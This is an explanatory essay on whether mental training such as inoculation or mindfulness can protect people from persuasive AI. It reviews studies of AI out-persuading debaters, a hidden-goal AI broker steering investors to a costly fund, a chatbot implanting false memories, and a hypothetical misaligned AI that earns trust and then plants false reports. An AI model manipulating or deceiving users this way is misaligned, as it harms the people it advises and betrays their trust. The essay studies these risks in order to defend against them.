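# Can individual mental training protect people against highly persuasive AI?

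## What is being asked, and how resistance to influence is measured

Resistance to persuasion is a person's ability to hold on to a belief, a memory or a choice while someone else tries to change it. Psychologists have tried to strengthen it through training since at least the 1960s, mostly with human persuaders in mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems now change people's minds in text conversation more effectively than champion debaters do. One possible defence is individual resilience, which is resistance based on a person's own skills and habits rather than on changes to the AI or outside help. The question is whether training can build enough of this resilience to protect people against highly persuasive AI.

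*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people made the decision that an AI with a hidden goal was steering them towards. In one scenario, volunteers seeking the highest return on an investment discussed three funds with an AI broker. The funds had different chances of paying off and different broker's fees. The broker had instructions, which the volunteers couldn't see, to steer them towards a fund that earned a high fee and wasn't the best one for them. The other three scenarios were hiring a candidate, giving a coding agent access to files, and picking a strategy to pitch to a board. The conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns, and the researchers gave the volunteers no training in resisting manipulation. When people faced the AI with a hidden goal on their own, they made the decision it was steering them towards 65.4% of the time.

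Whether her course would help depends a good deal on how the broker goes about it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, suggestion and memory distortion

The broker might give her true figures about the funds and sound reasons for interpreting them a certain way. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this rational persuasion. The persuader is open about their goals and presents relevant facts, and the listener changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it herself. A broker with a secret fee doesn't meet the condition about open goals, even if every figure is correct.

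Manipulation, on the same account, is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight signs of it in the model's replies, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and fear, and pressure to conform. Deception is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

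The line between manipulation and other influence is blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that a manipulated person doesn't fully understand what is happening to her, but people often recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason doesn't quite work either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that manipulative tactics such as peer pressure and charm don't seem to bypass reason, while believing what somebody tells you involves little conscious reasoning and is rarely manipulation. A rougher distinction is enough for judging a training, namely whether there is anything the person could notice and object to at the moment of influence.

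The psychologist William McDougall defined suggestion in 1919 as communication that leads someone to accept a proposition with conviction "in the absence of logically adequate grounds" (quoted in Biondi, Mazza and colleagues, 2020, *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*). Suggestibility is the tendency to respond in this way. Biondi and colleagues measured the form that matters in police interviews. An interviewer reads out a short story, waits 50 minutes, and asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. The interviewer then tells the person that they did badly and asks all 20 again. The "Yield" score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with at first, and the "Shift" score is the number of answers they change after the criticism.

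Suggestion can also alter what people experience. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* describes people who respond to suggestion with hallucinations, amnesia or movements that feel involuntary, and separates this from compliance, where someone goes along only outwardly. Researchers disagree about whether suggestibility is a single trait, according to the *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)*, so a low score on one test is weak evidence that someone would score low on another.

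In memory distortion, a person comes to rely on evidence that she never had. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery, and some of them then answered questions from a chatbot. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. When a participant said yes, the chatbot agreed, praised them and added detail about the car, without arguing for anything. In later questioning, these participants gave false memories on 36.4% of the misleading points, against 10.8% for people who had not been interviewed.

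A course that teaches the names of tactics can help our investor recognize them in conversation, and false urgency is fairly easy to recognize. The course helps her much less against a broker who recites true facts about one fund and leaves out the others, because there she needs to know about funds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes the related point that persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously weighs, whereas manipulation often works covertly, so a habit of weighing reasons carefully may never be triggered. Against suggestion, the useful habit would be asking "how do I know this?", but that doesn't help with a planted memory, since the honest answer is "I remember it". Checking for feelings of doubt may not help much either, since participants in the chatbot group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was in theirs.

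### The kinds of training

Mindfulness is the practice of paying attention to present experience without judging it. It ranges from a single guided exercise of about 15 minutes, which researchers call an induction, to years of meditation.

Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about persuaders' motives and tactics and how to cope with them. The lightest version is forewarning, which means telling people that a persuasion attempt is coming.

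Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of an attack, with rebuttals, so that they resist the full one later. The social psychologist William McGuire took the idea from vaccination in the 1960s. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) divides inoculation into a threat, which warns people that an attack is coming, and a pre-emptive refutation, which gives them the means to answer it. In the online game *Bad News*, the best-known modern version, players learn six common misinformation techniques (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, *Good News about Bad News*, 2020).

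Metacognitive practice trains people to monitor and regulate their own thinking, for example by judging how likely they are to be right and then checking whether they were.

### How far people move

Researchers who study these trainings and AI persuasion report their results in different units, and a result looks better in some units than in others.

The most direct measure is the percentage-point shift in attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had them chat with a persuader (for a median of 14 minutes in the first study), and asked again. They compared the average final rating with that of a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, which removes any change that comes from answering twice or from talking to a chatbot. On this measure, the elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the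 AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody shifted a little or that a few people changed sides. The average also depends on where people start, because someone already at 90 has little room to rise.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the investor buys the high-fee fund, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, some participants had a "warden", a second AI that watched the conversation and sent private warnings, and the hostile AI's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The same result can be reported as a drop of 35 percentage points, a risk ratio of 0.46 (30.4% divided by 65.4%),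 or an odds ratio of about 0.23 (odds of 0.44 divided by odds of 1.89), which sounds the most impressive.

*Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* (Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou, 2023) shows that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when an event is rare, but can be much larger when it is common. If 15 of 200 people in one group and 10 of 200 in the other have the event, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is nearly the same. If the counts are 150 and 100, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the odds ratio is 3. People often give in to AI persuaders in these experiments, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the effects of both the persuader and the defence.

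The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios for beliefs that crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 scale and for beliefs that hardened on the side where they began. Their comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means that the AI was no more likely than the cards to produce that change, though people in both groups may still have changed their beliefs.

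Studies of memory and mindfulness use all sorts of scales, and to compare them researchers standardise. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If attitude ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 5 points is a d of 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d runs too high in small samples, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends Hedges' g, which shrinks it slightly. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives the conversion, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

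g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

The correction lowers a d of 0.50 to a g of 0.48 when each group has ten people. With a hundred people in each group, g still rounds to 0.50.

### Discernment and response bias

A person could look highly resistant on all these measures by refusing everything. To distinguish good judgement from blanket refusal, psychologists use signal detection theory, which comes from research on the senses. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* uses it to separate discernment, the ability to tell real news from fake, from response bias, a general tendency to call news real or fake whatever its quality.

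Show someone a mixture of true and false claims and ask which ones they accept. Call the share of true claims they accept H, for hits, and the share of false claims they accept F, for false alarms. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the two ends of the scale, where a few percentage points are harder to gain. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) applied the formulas to headlines about COVID-19 in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. They explain that a d′ of 0 means guessing and a higher d′ is better. A c of 0 means no leaning, a positive c means a leaning towards judging things false, and a negative c means a leaning towards judging them true.

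Our investor takes a test before and after her course. The share of true claims she accepts falls from 80% to 65%, and the share of false claims from 40% to 25%. The last row of the table adds an imaginary classmate who had the same scores before the course and benefited more from it.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor, before | 80% | 40% | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
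| Investor, after | 65% | 25% | 0.39 | −0.67 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Classmate, after | 80% | 25% | 0.84 | −0.67 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

The course could truthfully advertise that her odds of accepting a false claim have halved, but she also now rejects 35 of every 100 true claims, up from 20. Her d′ has barely changed, so she is about as good as before at telling true claims from false ones. Her c has shifted from trusting to suspicious, which makes her harder to convince of any claim, true or false.

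With brokers, this would mean refusing honest ones more often as well as dishonest ones. The warden had a similar effect. When Wachowiak and colleagues also ran the conversations with honest AI advisers, the warden lowered those advisers' success rate by 8.6 points on average. In the investment scenario, it sometimes flagged an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation.

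Researchers disagree about whether real trainings share this fault. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game improved discrimination between true and fake Indian headlines. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments and found better discrimination with no rise in bias. One reason for the disagreement is that results can depend on the test items. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a shift in response bias alone can look like a benefit if the false items start out looking true and the true ones already look doubtful.

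A single c can also mislead, because someone who accepts claims that fit her views and rejects the rest can have a c near 0 and look balanced. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third quantity, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that don't.

### What a successful training would have to show

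Training should at least raise d′ and leave c roughly unchanged. Checking this requires testing people on true claims and honest advisers as well as false claims and dishonest advisers. Basol and colleagues measured players' ability to spot techniques in 18 headlines, but all of them were fake, so the test can't measure H. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. Their main outcome is the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims, and they separately check that belief in the true ones stays within a margin fixed in advance. This check matters because earlier research suggests that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news.

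Political attitudes are harder to score because there is often no agreed correct answer. If untrained people move 12 points on a tax policy after talking to an AI and trained people move 5, the trained group may have seen through a bad argument or ignored a good one. I put more weight on tasks with a better and a worse answer, like the choice of fund.

 

The effect of training also has to show up in what people do. Naming a tactic is a step toward that, but the outcome that matters to the investor is which fund she buys after a live conversation with a persuader that can change its approach when she objects. A headline can't adapt to objections, so success with headlines doesn't show whether training works in this harder case.

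Resistance also needs to be measured over time, because protection may fade sooner than the effects of the influence. The false memories that Chan and colleagues' chatbot produced were as common a week later (36.8%) as on the first day. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that the effect of an inoculation can diminish as people's memory of it fades, and that it may even backfire on people who distrust it and see the training itself as an attempt at manipulation. A test at the end of the lesson can't show whether the effect will fade, so the investor would need to take it again months later, when she may have forgotten the course and the broker may contact her again.

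## How persuasive AI is now, and what superhuman persuasion would mean

The stronger the persuader, the more a course in resisting influence has to achieve. The best measurements so far come from the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI beat champion debaters. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. In all, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether the other party was a person or an AI. Three experiments measured attitudes to UK policies, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

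### AI against the best human persuaders

The researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders as opponents. The first group was the top performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary online workers. The second was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers let them choose which policies to argue for and paid them for about eight hours of research. The third was canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group could win £1,000.

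| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The table's 4.1-point gap after coaching compares them with the AI systems in the same experiment. Against those systems, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points rather than 4.6, so coaching narrowed it by more than the table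 shows.

Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a smaller estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In the donation experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity, raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised it by 21.3p. The study's headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these two increases, not the total sums donated.

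Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation either. Fading matters a good deal for political opinions, which people hold for years before they vote on them, but it matters less for our investor, who may buy the fund the same day.

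The AI persuaders were ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models have since been released, though they aren't always more persuasive. The results come from paid volunteers typing to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater, and that humans might do better or worse face to face.

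### Speed and volume

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver quickly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

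The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average shift in attitude very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is good but not conclusive evidence that making more claims persuades people more, because slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

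More claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and the difference matters for training. A person can probably learn not to be impressed by the number of claims. But if every claim adds to the effect, she has to assess all 37, or one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation.

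Untrained people are bad at judging whether a persuader's claims are accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who already knew relatively little about the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively a lot (the 75th). These figures measure the gap between AI and humans, not how far AI moved people, so they don't show whether knowledge protected anyone against AI. For example, AI might have moved the less informed by 14 points and humans might have moved them by 7. The 5.4-point lead among the well informed could then mean shifts of 14 and 8.6, with knowledge giving no protection against AI,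 or shifts of 9 and 3.6, with knowledge giving quite a lot.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Earlier experiments had already suggested that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They gave each model one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

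Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, mattered more, with some methods raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating a much larger version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore doesn't need the resources of a leading laboratory.

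The gains tended to come with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade, because telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, a large number of factual claims is weak evidence that they are less reliable.

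The researchers also estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Everyday conversations and repeated contact

In all these experiments the AI had instructions to persuade. An ordinary chatbot usually has none, but its replies still contain persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations with five models, based on Reddit questions about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of the most upvoted human answers to the same questions.

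That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the audit counted a logical appeal as a technique, and 69% of the AI replies contained one. The users were also simulated, so no real person's mind could have changed. But the result does reveal a problem with simply training people to treat every persuasive technique as a warning sign. Someone trained this way would distrust almost everything a chatbot wrote, including its good advice. In signal detection terms, she would become more distrustful (a higher c) without getting better at telling good advice from bad (no higher d′).

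*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-question quiz in which people were paid for correct answers. On each question, a persuader argued for one of two answers, which was right or wrong at random. Everyone knew the advice might be unhelpful. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a paid human. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

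A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people could tell Claude's right answers from its wrong ones nearly as well as they could with the human persuaders (d′ of 1.3 and 1.4). They were also more ready to go along with Claude whether it was right or wrong (c of −0.55, compared with −0.33 for humans), which seems to explain most of its extra success.

Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question as the quiz went on. This analysis was exploratory, and the decline was statistically significant only where Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that people followed Claude less often after staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no real difference.

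Even without training, these people learned to discount an unreliable source within ten questions. But they could catch Claude's errors only where they already felt sure of the answer, and the researchers had made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The investor would have far less to learn from if her broker gave her sound advice for a year and then misled her once.

### Grades of superhuman persuasion

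Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders can. The definition doesn't specify how much more effectively. In a comment on the post *AI 57*, a reader considers a human scammer who succeeds with 2% of targets and asks whether a superhuman one would succeed with 3%, or 30%, or never exceed 4% because nobody can reliably trick the other 96%. An AI that succeeded with 3% would be superhuman by this definition but would still fail with almost everyone.

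It also doesn't specify what means the persuader has, and training is likely to help more against some means than others. The lowest grade is better arguments within a single conversation, which current AI has reached, at least in text and with strangers. At this grade, the person can see everything the persuader does, and in principle she can stop, check the claims and come back the next day.

Long-built trust is a stronger means. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, suggested that AI systems will become more persuasive as they form ongoing relationships with their users. The 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* works through an example. A politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen. Months of good advice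 later, the AI reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The report is false, but it looks just like all the reports that were true. Trusting the AI has been the sensible policy up to that point, and a rival who stops to check everything will be slower. (Trust can also grow for worse reasons, such as sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.)

At the next grade, the AI controls much of the wider information that reaches a person. In the same example, the politician looks for confirmation and finds it. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser seems absent, a think tank has published unflattering graphs, and constituents are writing in. All of this traces back to the AI, and when the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. Being careful doesn't help much here, because checking a claim against other sources only works if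 they are independent. The post assumes a badly misaligned AI, considerably more capable than today's, and no safeguards. Even then, its author doesn't expect the AI to be able to convince people that 1+1=3.

The highest grade would consist of words, images or sounds that bypass deliberation and change what a person believes or does, whatever she thinks about them. This is speculation. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* mentions hypnotic suggestibility and social pressure as ways around the part of the mind that considers arguments, but those are ordinary human influences with ordinary limits. The post itself points to "AI psychosis", in which some people have wrecked their lives over delusions developed with a chatbot. These cases are real and serious, but they seem to be rare and to affect vulnerable people more than others. They don't show that any input would work on most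 people. If one did, training that works by improving deliberation would be useless against it.

### How far can persuasion go?

Some people doubt that AI can get far beyond the lowest of these grades. They think words have only limited power over someone who has reasons to resist, however clever the speaker is.

The findings on model size give the sceptics some support. In a 2025 study described by Bocconi University, Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and others had 24 models of very different sizes write messages of about 200 words on US policy issues. They concluded that an AI persuasion apocalypse may not be imminent, at least not from making models bigger. Returns were still modest in the *Levers* experiments, which used whole conversations. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 1.6 points, so a developer has to multiply the computing by about four for every further point.

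A model can also become more persuasive without getting larger. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. On their trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages, by 41% for one model and 52% for another, so a study of 200-word messages probably understates how persuasive AI can be.

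A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* tentatively offers another sceptical argument. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and reproduce, so evolution may already have brought human brains close to the limit of persuasive ability, though not of mathematical ability. The limited-speed experiment weakens this argument, because AI beat the coached debaters by writing about five times as much almost instantly, which a person can't do however persuasive humans have evolved to be.

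A better argument is that persuasion provokes resistance. In the 2025 post *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, a writer for the prediction market Manifold describes opening a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and promising to try very hard to settle it as "no". For a month people tried flattery, threats, cat pictures and daily essays. When one side pushed harder, so did the other, and the writer concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic". *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a similar view about politics, that society adapts to anyone who seeks too much power, but objects that dictators have taken power anyway.

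Someone has to be there to push back, though, and the investor talks to her broker in private, with nobody else to argue for the cheaper fund. And the Manifold writer gave in, settling the market as "yes" the morning after its last day, largely because of about $4,000 in charitable donations and one user's persistence. As commenters said, this may be better evidence about bribery than about verbal persuasion. Still, the writer had known exactly what was coming, had promised in public to resist, and had put the chance of holding out at about 80%.

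The writer also argued that AI wasn't yet superhuman at persuasion, since beating "bored undergrads in a chat window" proves little. The 2026 results have made that claim out of date for text conversations, but they don't meet the writer's own standard, which is getting someone to do something they have firmly decided not to do. Changing opinions on policy or getting a share of a £1 bonus is much easier.

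Persuasion also depends on attention, and few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot unless somebody pays them. But people do spend that long with chatbots they have chosen, and hundreds of millions use one every week. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would renew an effect that fades over months or make people warier, as happened in the quiz.

The sceptics' best comparison may be with human advisers. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that experts often exaggerate the importance of their own field or have political biases, and that governments have survived them. The post's author replies that human advisers could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still did most of the thinking. An AI that also summarises documents and meetings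 would leave decision-makers less of the thinking to do. The commenter agrees that they would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for this.

The economist Bryan Caplan is sceptical more broadly. An interviewer for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as doubtful that AI will bring extreme, rapid change. In that interview, Caplan describes a school that teaches only true stories about bad things that Jews have done. Every story would pass a fact-check, but the pupils would come away with a wildly false picture. Caplan thinks news works in much the same way, and that a psychologically normal person can hardly follow a very biased source for long without picking up its views. He thinks knowing about the bias doesn't solve the problem, because correcting for it every time takes so much mental effort.

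## Mindfulness and false memories

Caplan worried that correcting for biased sources takes constant mental effort. Mindfulness might help make that effort a habit, because people who practise it spend a lot of time noticing where their attention has gone. Someone good at this could perhaps catch herself half-believing a claim only because a broker keeps repeating it. *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation* (Wilson, Mickes et al., 2015) reported that 15 minutes of meditation made students more likely to falsely remember seeing a word, but most later experiments haven't found this effect.

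### Styles and amounts of practice

Mindfulness meditation has two main styles. In focused attention, the meditator keeps her mind on one thing, usually her breath, and returns to it when she notices she has drifted. In open monitoring, she stays aware of whatever comes up, including sounds, feelings and thoughts, without singling anything out or reacting to it. *The Influence of Focused Attention and Open Monitoring Mindfulness Meditation States* (Bitton, Chatburn and Immink, 2023) describes a theory that focused attention strengthens a person's control over what she takes in, while open monitoring loosens it. If this is right, a finding about one style may not hold for the other, and several of the memory studies used a mixture of the two.

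Nearly all the evidence on mindfulness and false memories comes from single-session inductions, which last between 3 and 30 minutes in these studies and aim at a temporary state. The listeners are mostly students who have never meditated. Anyone recommending mindfulness as a defence against manipulation presumably has regular practice in mind. Weeks or years of training may also change trait mindfulness, which is how mindful someone is in daily life and varies even among people who have never meditated.

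### The DRM task

The usual test for false memories is named after the psychologists Deese, Roediger and McDermott. People see a list of 15 related words, one at a time, including garbage, waste, can, refuse, sewage, bag, junk and rubbish. Then they write down every word they can remember. Many write "trash", which wasn't on the list. Researchers call this missing word the critical item.

People are highly confident in these false memories, often say they specifically remember the word appearing, and can still make the error weeks or months later, according to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021). Telling them about the trick in advance makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it.

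Psychologists have two main explanations. In the activation-monitoring account, each word on the list slightly activates related words in memory. Since all 15 are related to "trash", that word becomes very active, and the person then has to work out whether it feels familiar because she saw it or because she thought of it. In the fuzzy-trace account, memory stores the general meaning of an experience separately from its exact details. The details fade faster than the general meaning, which "trash" fits closely.

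### The experiments that started the argument

Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 153 students at the University of California, San Diego, to hear one of two 15-minute recordings. One told listeners to focus on their breath without judging anything, and the other told them to think about whatever came to mind. Everyone then saw the words on the "trash" list for a second and a half each and typed what they remembered.

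Among the meditators, 39% falsely recalled "trash", compared with 20% of the mind-wanderers (d = 0.50). The two groups correctly recalled about the same number of words (7.0 and 6.8) and added about the same number of other wrong ones, so the meditators weren't simply worse at the task. But each student was tested on only one list, which gave a single yes-or-no result per student. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 29% to 49% for the meditators and 12% to 31% for the mind-wanderers.

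A second experiment, with 140 students, used six lists before the recording and six different ones after it. Afterwards the meditators falsely recalled 34% of the critical items and the mind-wanderers 26% (d = 0.38). The meditators' rate had risen since the first six lists and the mind-wanderers' hadn't changed, so Wilson and colleagues concluded that meditation increases false recall, rather than mind-wandering reducing it.

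The third experiment tested recognition. The researchers made 200 pairs of closely associated words, such as "foot" and "shoe". The 215 students studied one word, picked at random, from each of 100 pairs. In the test, they saw one word from each of those pairs, again picked at random, and said whether it was old or new. A student who had studied "foot" might therefore have to reject "shoe", a word she had probably thought of but hadn't seen. All the students then listened to the meditation recording and repeated the study and test with the other 100 pairs.

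Correct recognition barely changed, from 72% to 71%, but false recognition rose from 20% to 25%. As a result, accuracy (d′) fell from 1.60 to 1.42 and response bias (c) fell from 0.15 to 0.085. Taken at face value, the lower bias means that students had become slightly more willing to say they recognized a word.

### Why attention without judgement might blur memory

Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from. Psychologists call it reality monitoring when the choice is between something a person perceived and something she only thought of. She has at least two clues, because perceiving something tends to leave sensory detail, such as how a word looked on the screen, and thinking of something tends to leave a trace of the thinking. If she remembers reading "garbage" and "rubbish" and thinking "these are all about trash", she has a reason to leave "trash" off her answers.

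Wilson and colleagues suggest that meditation removes the second clue, the record of mental work. Meditators practise letting things come to mind without doing anything with them. If a student studies the list while still in that frame of mind, "trash" may come to mind without leaving such a record, so it later feels like a word she saw.

This predicts that students will recognise the words they saw as easily as before but find it harder to reject words they only thought of. In the recognition experiment, hits did stay level while false alarms rose.

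It also explains the change in c, which might otherwise look like a separate effect. If the hit rate stays fixed and z(F) rises, d′ falls by the same amount and c falls by half that amount. The students' d′ fell by 0.18 and their c by about 0.07, which is close to half. Their measured bias could therefore shift even if they required as much evidence as before to say "old". If they had only required less evidence, their hits would have risen along with their false alarms and d′ would have stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues also consider the possibility that meditators rely on familiarity and stop trying to recollect where a word came from. On the simplest version of that idea, hits should have fallen.

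The explanation fits the data well, but the recognition experiment had no group that didn't meditate. Before the second test, all 215 students had already studied 100 words and taken a test on them, so tiredness or confusion between the two sets of words could also have made them less accurate. Wilson and colleagues also inferred the missing traces of thinking from the pattern of errors and did not measure them.

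### A larger test with a better control group

In 2020 Sherman and Grange, in *Exploring the impact of mindfulness on false-memory susceptibility*, published a preregistered attempt to repeat the "trash" result. They analysed data from 287 people, who spent 15 minutes on a mindfulness recording, a mind-wandering recording or join-the-dots puzzles. Everyone then studied 12 lists, with a recall test after each one and a recognition test at the end. The trial was double-blind. Software assigned people to groups, so the experimenter in the room didn't know who was doing what. (Wilson no longer had access to the original recordings, because the senior researcher, Edmund Fantino, had died. Wilson supplied similar ones by the same speaker.)

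| | Mindfulness | Mind-wandering | Join-the-dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| False recall of critical items | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| Correct recognition | 74% | 78% | 74% |
| False recognition of critical items | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Rise in mindfulness score | 15.8 | 12.8 | 0.1 |

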